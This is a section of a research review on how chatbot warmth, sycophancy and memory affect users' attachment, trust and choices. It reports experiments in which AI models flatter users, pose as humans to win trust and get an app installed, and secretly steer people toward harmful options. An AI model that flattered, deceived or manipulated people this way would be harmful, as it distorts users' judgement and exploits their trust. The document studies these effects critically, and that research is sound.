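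## Trials lasting weeks: turning relationship-building up and down

A chatbot could benefit from building attachment only if its behaviour makes people attached. A friendly manner might please people on the first day but irritate them by the twentieth. To test how a chatbot's behaviour affects attachment over time, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one, and questioned them repeatedly over several weeks.

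*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which followed about 2,000 people in the UK for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a personal bond and measured how users' attitudes changed. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, so the trial tests some of her predictions.

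### How a steering vector works

The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to tell it to be warm, but a user can undo that by asking it to act more like a tool. When the team simulated such requests, models given their personality through written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, so the team changed the model internally instead.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations ($A$), which a series of layers revise in turn. A steering vector ($v$) is another list of the same length. The researchers multiply it by a chosen number, $\lambda$, and add it to the activations at one layer, so that $A$ becomes $A + \lambda v$. The later layers then process the changed activations as usual. A larger $\lambda$ produces more of the target behaviour, and a negative one produces its opposite.

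To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message. The relationship-seeking reply, $r_T$, might joke, express emotion, claim personal experiences or show an interest in the user's life, while the relationship-avoiding reply, $r_O$, stayed formal. An algorithm then adjusted $v$ to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid A + dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid A)} - d\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid A + dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid A)}\right)\right]$$

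Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a reply, so each fraction compares that probability with and without the vector. The value of $d$ is randomly +1 or −1. When it is +1, the algorithm improves its score by making the warm reply more likely and the formal one less likely. When it is −1, the algorithm subtracts the vector and does the reverse. $\sigma$ is the same function as $S$ in the robot-arm model, and $\beta$ controls how far the language model can move from its original behaviour.

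The team applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and checked the result with 297 people, who read and held conversations with $\lambda$ set between −1.5 and +1.5. They then rated the AI on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Ratings rose linearly with $\lambda$, and the AI remained coherent except at the extremes. The main trial used five settings, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This report calls the two positive settings "warm" and the two negative ones "cold".

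As a side effect, the vector steadily raised the model's sycophancy score, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though most of the model's abilities barely changed between −1 and +1. Warmer versions were therefore also more inclined to agree with the user, and their effects in the trial could come from friendliness, flattery or both.

### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them completed at least one conversation. Participants talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised two other features:

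- **Topic.** Half the participants discussed their own health, work or relationships. The other half debated UK policy with an AI that argued for one side.
- **Memory.** Half talked to an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half to one that started afresh each day.

The researchers preregistered their primary analyses. Their main test compared the average of the two warm versions with the average of the two cold ones, leaving out the unmodified model. Each effect in the table below is therefore the difference between a warm chatbot and a deliberately cold one. Switching from an ordinary chatbot to a warm one would probably have a smaller effect. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

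| Outcome | When measured | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | Weekly | +2.7 |
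| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | Weekly | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end | +5.8 |

Most of these outcomes, including engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship, peaked at about $\lambda = 0.5$ and were lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people find excessive emotion or claims of personal experience off-putting in a machine.

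They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a $\lambda$ of 0.28, so commercial chatbots were approaching the level that people in the trial found most appealing.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to seek it again. The two usually go together because people return to what they enjoy, but a gambler may feel compelled to play a machine that stopped being fun long ago. Wanting without liking can signal dependence because enjoyment no longer limits use. Someone who feels an urge to visit a chatbot may keep doing so after the pleasure fades.

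Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable each conversation was. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions more. Developers usually collect preferences for training from single conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage.

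The main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones (p = 0.045 for the difference in trend), even though liking for the warm versions was falling.

Kirk and colleagues argue that this pattern differs from a good marriage, where excitement can fade as attachment deepens, because the feeling of being connected and understood also declined. It fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with the warm versions.

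These data show a small gap between liking and wanting, but the finding depends on how well one question measures wanting. A person can be sad that something has ended without feeling driven to return to it. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both access to the AI and a paid task. Losing the paid task may have contributed to the rise in every group, but it would not explain why sadness rose faster in the warm groups.

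A behavioural test gave a more mixed result. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (66 against 36). The version at 0.5 received the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also received so many that the planned comparison of warm and cold found no significant difference.

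Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% whose wanting rose as their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. Warm versions made this pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one (p = 0.025, one-sided). Comparing warm, emotional conversations with cold, political ones gave about one extra case for every 11 people.

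The label overstates the evidence for any one person. The sorting uses only the direction of change, so someone whose sadness rose from 2 to 4 out of 100 could be in the same group as someone who became distraught. Some people will also be in the group by chance. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect about 28% to show both. The actual figure was 23%, which is lower because liking and wanting usually moved together. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence than the 23% itself.

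### Reliance, trust and memory

None of the trial's seven weekly questions was directly about trust. The closest were about reliance, and the researchers combined two of them into one score. One was whether participants had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The other was whether they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions, which is nearer to emotional reliance.

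Warmth raised the combined score by 2.7 points but barely changed ratings of helpfulness (confidence interval −1.9 to +2.3). So people relied on the warm AI slightly more without finding it more useful, as one would expect if affection can increase reliance by itself. However, part of the increase may be a wish for more conversation, and people reported their own reliance, so the result does not establish that warmth made anyone follow advice they would otherwise have ignored.

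Kirk and colleagues also gave participants weekly tasks in which they discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and considered donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results could show whether warmth changes participants' choices, but the researchers left them for a separate paper.

Emotional topics raised the reliance score by 8.6 points, more than warmth did. Part of this effect comes from the study design, because someone who talks about sleeping badly receives much more advice to act on than someone who argues about tax policy.

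Memory had surprisingly little effect, although the socioaffective alignment paper had predicted that it would strengthen the sense of a relationship. Participants easily noticed the memory, rating the AI's recall at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. But it did not significantly change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, and it moved their view of the AI only 3 points from tool towards friend. Even without memory, participants thought the warm versions remembered them better than the cold ones. A chatbot may therefore be able to seem familiar to users without knowing much about them.

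### Wellbeing and beliefs about AI

Using a warm chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on participants' wellbeing compared with using a cold one. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small average effects in either direction.

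The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. Short follow-up can make the effects of chatbots look better, as in the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), where people felt less lonely after each session with a chatbot than before it. But loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, possibly because daily questions about how people felt came across as caring.

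In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with another 1,506 people, who had a single session and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. The emotional group's health was about the same as theirs, while the policy group's was slightly better. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a month of emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. They did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than those within the main trial.

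Some of the clearest changes were in what people believed about AI. The warm versions made AI assistants seem 11 points more conscious and raised belief that they really are conscious or have feelings by 4.9 points, though most participants still thought AI was not conscious. A single session had no significant effect on whether people believed AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings, so it took repeated contact with one chatbot to change what they thought about AI assistants in general.

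### ChatGPT by voice and text

An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI led to different conclusions about warmth. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The 981 people in the final analysis talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day.

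The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The dependence questions asked about distress when separated from the chatbot and about needing it, so they come close to what this report calls emotional reliance. Except in the last row, the figures below compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
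|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Longer daily use (one standard deviation) | +0.03 | +0.10 |

These effects are small. The standard deviation of dependence scores across people was 0.73 after the first week, so even the largest difference is about 0.15 standard deviations.

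The finding that a more expressive voice went with less dependence seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues. A partial explanation is that the trial changed the content of the conversations as well as the medium, so the more human-like versions were not necessarily more emotionally supportive. An automated classifier found empathy in 47% of the text version's messages, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people also revealed more about themselves in text. The explanation is only partial because the neutral voice was the least empathetic but did not produce the least dependence.

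Comparing people who spent equal time also creates a statistical problem, because voice users chose to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users. If talking longer increases dependence, holding time constant removes that part of voice's effect. If people prone to dependence also talk longer, the adjustment can create a difference between the groups even if voice has no effect. The comparison therefore does not measure how a voice chatbot would affect an average person who could use it as much as they liked.

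Participants chose how long to talk, so the association with longer use is not evidence of cause. People who were becoming lonely may have talked longer. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence, both in this trial and among ordinary ChatGPT users. This makes the association more credible but does not establish the direction of cause.

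Unlike Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues measured trust. People who trusted ChatGPT more also became more dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13), but Fang and colleagues asked about trust only at the end of the study and describe the result as exploratory. Trust and dependence may each lead to the other, or a habit of giving high ratings may raise both scores.

The two trials' results also seem to conflict on personal conversations, which raised reliance in one trial and lowered dependence in the other. But the trials used different comparisons, and an open-ended chat can also be personal and can include practical help. The wellbeing results are fairly consistent, and were slightly worse for personal topics in both trials.

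Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ChatGPT trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They found that a month of daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards taking their troubles to AI rather than to other people, but only when the conversations became personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) uses the same trial to argue that ordinary use of a general chatbot can have this effect even when users don't seek emotional support. Random assignment supports the claim that personal conversations caused the shift where the researchers assigned a personal topic, but users who brought up personal matters themselves may already have been becoming more open to confiding in an AI.

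### Replika and word games

Neither trial had a randomly assigned group that did something other than talk to a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or the holidays caused the slight falls in loneliness and socialising over the month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, included such a group. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and completed their task 6.6 days a week on average.

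The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. But with 155 people finishing, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times larger than the wellbeing effects that Kirk and colleagues could rule out. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the other group after one and two weeks, but this difference was no longer significant by the third week.

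Guingrich and Graziano think people differed in ways the average does not show. Those who began with a stronger wish for social contact tended to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more human-like tended to report a larger effect on their social lives (0.52), usually for the better. Lonelier people did not see it as more human-like.

The researchers propose that wanting contact leads people to attribute a mind to the chatbot, which in turn affects their relationships. But they did not randomise how human-like Replika seemed, and the same people rated both its human-likeness and its social effect. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to their game also reported a greater social effect from it, and in the researchers' model this link was about as strong as for Replika (0.31 and 0.30). Some people may simply give higher ratings to everything.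 On the separate social health questionnaire, seeing Replika as human-like made no significant difference.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Only 14 of 65 Replika users had, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Continued use measures wanting more directly than sadness or a stated intention does, because nobody was paying participants any longer. The result suggests that three weeks of assigned chatbot use creates a habit in few people. It doesn't show whether a warmer chatbot would have kept more users than a colder one. A minority who return every day could also still matter a great deal.

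Earlier studies that Guingrich and Graziano review had mixed results. In one, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and they liked it less as time went on. In another, 89 people used a chatbot socially for five weeks and became more attached to it but not more dependent.

### Attrition and assigned use

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start. They may not stay comparable if many people leave, especially when people quit one version of a chatbot but would have stayed with another.

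| Trial | Started | Included at the end | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 1,820 (90%) | Five levels of relationship-seeking |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 981 (39%) | Text and two voices, three types of topic |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 155 (85%) | Replika and word games |

Kirk and colleagues found no difference in drop-out between their groups. The loss of participants in the ChatGPT trial is more worrying because it includes people whom the researchers excluded for missing three days in a row, sending too few messages or not keeping to text or voice as instructed. People who disliked their chatbot were more likely to do these things, so the results describe those who were willing to keep using it. The researchers also took their baseline measure of dependence after the first week of use, so that baseline includes any attachment people formed during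 that week.

Studies of people who already use companion apps can last much longer than trials that assign use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. Because the study did not assign use, other causes could also explain this result. For example, a person whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a companion app, even if the app does no harm. More than 60% of the original group also did not return, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who left.

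Another problem is that trial participants are assigned a chatbot rather than choosing to use one. To test how much this matters, Shi and colleagues ran two experiments in which they asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Only people who had wanted an AI rated AI support higher than human support. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever they had wanted at first. Trials that assign everyone a chatbot may therefore underestimate how much willing users enjoy it, but they can still detect a shift in preference.

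The trials also kept daily use close to a fixed amount. Outside a trial, a warm chatbot might affect someone mainly by keeping them talking for two hours instead of ten minutes. Kirk and colleagues could not observe this because every group had the same schedule, so their result on wellbeing applies to brief daily conversations.

### Average effects and individual users

Kirk and colleagues provide strong evidence that a chatbot's behavior changes how people report feeling about it. Participants were randomly assigned to different versions, so the differences between groups are average causal effects. To steer a particular user, a system would need a transition model for that user rather than an average across users.

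The difference is visible in the statistics. Leaving out topic and memory, the model that Kirk and colleagues fitted to their weekly measures has the form

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + f(\lambda_i) + \beta_1 t + \beta_2\lambda_i t + u_{0i} + u_{1i}t + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the answer that person $i$ gives in week $t$, $f(\lambda_i)$ is the effect of their version of the AI, and $\beta_2$ is how much that version changes the trend. The terms $u_{0i}$ and $u_{1i}$ allow each person their own starting level and trend, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The model can therefore describe someone whose sadness rose quickly, but it cannot show how much of the rise was due to the AI's warmth, because each person used only one version and we do not know how they would have felt with another.

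Very different reactions can also produce the same average. Suppose that warmth raises sadness at parting by 6 points on average. Everyone's score might rise by 6, or one person in five might rise by 30 while the rest stay the same. In the second case, a system that could recognise the susceptible fifth would have far more power over them than the average suggests. Guingrich and Graziano looked for such a group and found that 31 Replika users with signs of psychological vulnerability reported no greater social effects than the other 47. With so few participants, they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

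Each participant also had the same $\lambda$ for the whole month. The trial therefore compared 20 days of warmth with 20 days of coldness. It did not measure how one affectionate message affects someone who is already attached, or whether warmth has a different effect after a cold week than at the start. The robot-arm researchers could fit a transition model because they recorded how trust changed after each success or failure. A chatbot trial could come closer to that by randomizing $\lambda$ daily for each person and asking about trust and attachment before and after each conversation. Researchers would have to account for effects that carry over from one day to the next, and switching between affection and distance from day to day might itself make people anxious.

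## Experiments on whether trust changes what people do

Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot can change how people feel about it. But a user can be attached to a chatbot and still ignore its advice, so to show that steering trust affects decisions, researchers need evidence that people choose differently because their trust has risen.

A chatbot's conduct changes a choice through trust if it raises trust and the higher trust then changes the choice. The size of this effect is the size of the first step multiplied by the size of the second. In the earlier made-up example, high-trust users accept the index fund 80% of the time and low-trust users 20%. If a friendlier manner moved one user in ten from low to high trust, acceptance would rise by a tenth of the 60-point gap, or 6 percentage points.

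People's trust and their choices can also change together without one causing the other. For example, a chatbot with better arguments might persuade people to choose differently, and they might trust it more afterwards because they liked the arguments. To test whether trust itself affects choices, researchers have to change trust while keeping the advice the same. Few experiments on chatbots have done this.

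### Flattery in personal disputes

The largest body of evidence on sycophancy and trust comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

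The team then ran three preregistered experiments with people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

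The table gives the estimated difference between the flattering and critical versions. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
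| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People who received approval trusted the adviser more, were more eager to return to it and were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects on judgement were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it.

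Most of these outcomes are ratings and stated intentions. The outcome closest to behaviour is a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval. The researchers did not check whether anyone returned to the chatbot, and few of the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial kept using the app after the study ended.

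Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap in trust came from approval raising trust and how much from disapproval lowering it. However, the approving version endorsed people's conduct about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was probably the more familiar of the two.

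Participants do not seem to have noticed the flattery. In their written comments, they called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one. They chose what to write, though, so some may have had suspicions they did not mention.

### Does trust explain the effect of flattery?

Cheng and colleagues measured trust alongside people's judgements of the dispute, after the reply had influenced both. A person who is told she was right may trust the adviser because she likes the verdict, in which case her trust is a result of the persuasion and not a cause of it.

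One of the experiments with imagined disputes provides a better test, because it also changed trust without changing the advice. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from another person and others that theirs came from an AI. The human label raised trust in the adviser's ability by 0.56 points, slightly less than flattery did, and trust in its integrity by 1.09 points, more than flattery did. If advice influences people because they trust the adviser, the human label should have made both the flattering and the critical replies more convincing. Cheng and colleagues found that the label did not significantly change either reply's effect on people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

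This is evidence that trust is not the main pathway, at least for a single reply from a stranger. It does not rule out a modest contribution from trust, because detecting a change in the effect of flattery takes a larger sample than detecting the effect itself. People may also mean different things by "integrity" when they rate a person and when they rate a machine.

The flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's view of it. The flattery may have worked through this omission, since someone who hears only reasons to feel justified has less cause to apologise, whether or not she trusts the source.

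Perceived objectivity may also have contributed, since flattery had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. But this perception was not randomly assigned, and some participants may have called the adviser objective because they had already accepted the verdict.

Friendliness mattered much less than agreement. In the experiment with 804 people, half the replies used a warm, informal style and half a machine-like one. Style did not significantly affect how people judged the dispute. Its only detectable effect on their view of the adviser was a modest change in how much they trusted its integrity, and this effect depended on whether the reply was flattering. Jain and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreeing with users raised their trust when the model was less friendly. These results make it more likely that agreement caused some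 of the attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the warmer versions were also more sycophantic.

### Warmth and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that training chatbots to be warm can make them less accurate, so users' greater trust in warm chatbots could do harm. The paper defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, so warmth in this sense is a cue to trust.

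The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after this training. The test questions covered medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Before the training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Afterwards they made more mistakes on all four kinds of question:

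- Medical questions: 8.6 percentage points more
- Common misconceptions: 8.4 points more
- Conspiracy theories and disinformation: 5.4 points more
- General knowledge: 4.9 points more

The estimated average increase was 7.4 points. Relative to the original error rates, the models made about 60% more mistakes. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

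The researchers also added a sentence to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. This changed how much accuracy the warm models lost:

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A statement that the stakes were high or low | 7.4 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
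| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The teacher talks to her chatbot about her father's illness and then asks it about money. If she mentions that she is sad, or says what she hopes the answer will be, a warm model is especially likely to make mistakes that the original model would have avoided. The experiment tested single questions, so it does not show what effect five weeks of personal conversation would have.

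To check that warmth was responsible for the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The resulting changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. Their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics were mostly unchanged, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

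Later work suggests that the damage depends partly on how developers produce the warmth. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training can also make models easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk into producing harmful material. They rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, which reduced this vulnerability in tests on four models.

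The two studies do not fully agree. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their models a standard set of harmful requests and found that the warm versions refused about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang's remedy also addresses safety and may not restore factual accuracy. Still, the remedy is some evidence that a model can learn a warm manner without learning to give in to users.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results matter for calibration because a user who treats a warm manner as a sign of reliability will sometimes be relying on a less accurate model. They did not measure whether people trusted the warm models more or acted on their answers. Cheng and colleagues found that friendly style alone had little effect on trust, so it's unclear how many users mistake warmth for reliability.

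### Conversation history and memory profiles

Jain and colleagues based their finding that memory makes some models more sycophantic on ten disputes adapted from the same Reddit forum. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

The increases they report are in percentage points, so a rise of 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro takes it from 30% to about 75%.

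| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's chat history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. In line with this, they found no significant link between how accurately a model inferred someone's personality and how often it took that person's side, so a chatbot can become more agreeable towards a user without understanding her better.

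Echoing a user's opinions does seem to require knowing what they are. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the participant's history. Participants then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, including the history made no significant difference. But explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the participant's politics very accurately than when it had been unable to infer them.

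GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, was the only one that did not become significantly more sycophantic when given either history or a profile. But without any context, it found no fault with the user in 41% of cases, more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Jain and colleagues did not measure trust or decisions. Their findings and those of Cheng and colleagues together suggest that memory makes a chatbot more flattering and that flattery makes users trust it more, but neither study tested this whole sequence on people. The memory results also come from 38 students, and commercial systems may build and use user profiles differently.

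### A week of messages

Most of the evidence so far comes from a single reply or a short conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines trust that developed over a week. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI agent could gain the same kind of trust as a human in a type of fraud where criminals build a close relationship with someone online before asking for money.

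Each participant texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The researchers then told participants the truth. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

Participants gave the AI a higher overall trust score than the human partner (p = 0.007). The clearest differences were in emotional trust and in how connected people felt. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). In this report's terms, the AI was better at creating rapport, but the evidence that people thought it more dependable is weaker. For the request involving the app, 46% of participants complied with the AI and 18% with the human.

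With 22 people, those percentages correspond to roughly ten installations of the AI's app and four of the human's. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but the result is fragile. If those counts are right, an exact test that accounts for the fact that each person met both partners would give a p-value below 0.05 only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If one person installed only the human's app, the p-value would be 0.07.

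Several things other than trust could explain the gap. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have found one app more useful than the other. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it had more contact with them. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties, and they may have put in less effort than a motivated person would.

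The researchers measured trust in a survey at the end of the experiment, after participants had received the request. Agreeing to the request or finding it odd could have changed their ratings. It would help to know whether individuals tended to comply with whichever partner they trusted more, although a partner's attentiveness could increase both trust and compliance. Participants also thought they were trusting a person. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust identical advice more when they think a human wrote it, so participants might have trusted an openly artificial partner less.

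### Advisers with a hidden aim

A chatbot could use a person's trust to steer her towards a choice that benefits someone else. Two experiments gave AI advisers a hidden aim and compared what people chose.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three AI agents for at least ten turns. A neutral agent tried to help, a manipulative agent secretly aimed to promote one harmful option, and a third had the same secret aim plus a list of psychological tactics. All three ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality.

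| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved towards a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
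| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent on purchases, which would make the effect there somewhat smaller.)

The list of tactics did not make the agent better at moving people towards harmful options, but more participants noticed that something was wrong when the decision was about a purchase. Most participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about hidden motives, so the last two rows may understate how many people had doubts.

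The study measured attitudes to AI in general before the conversations. People with greater trust in AI tended to make more harmful choices about purchases, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Because this measure came before the choice, it is better for testing whether trust affects choices than a rating given afterwards. However, it covers only the trust people already had, and Sabour and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents increased it. The manipulative agents also gave different advice from the neutral one, so they may have succeeded because their arguments were misleading, regardless of what people thought of the agents.

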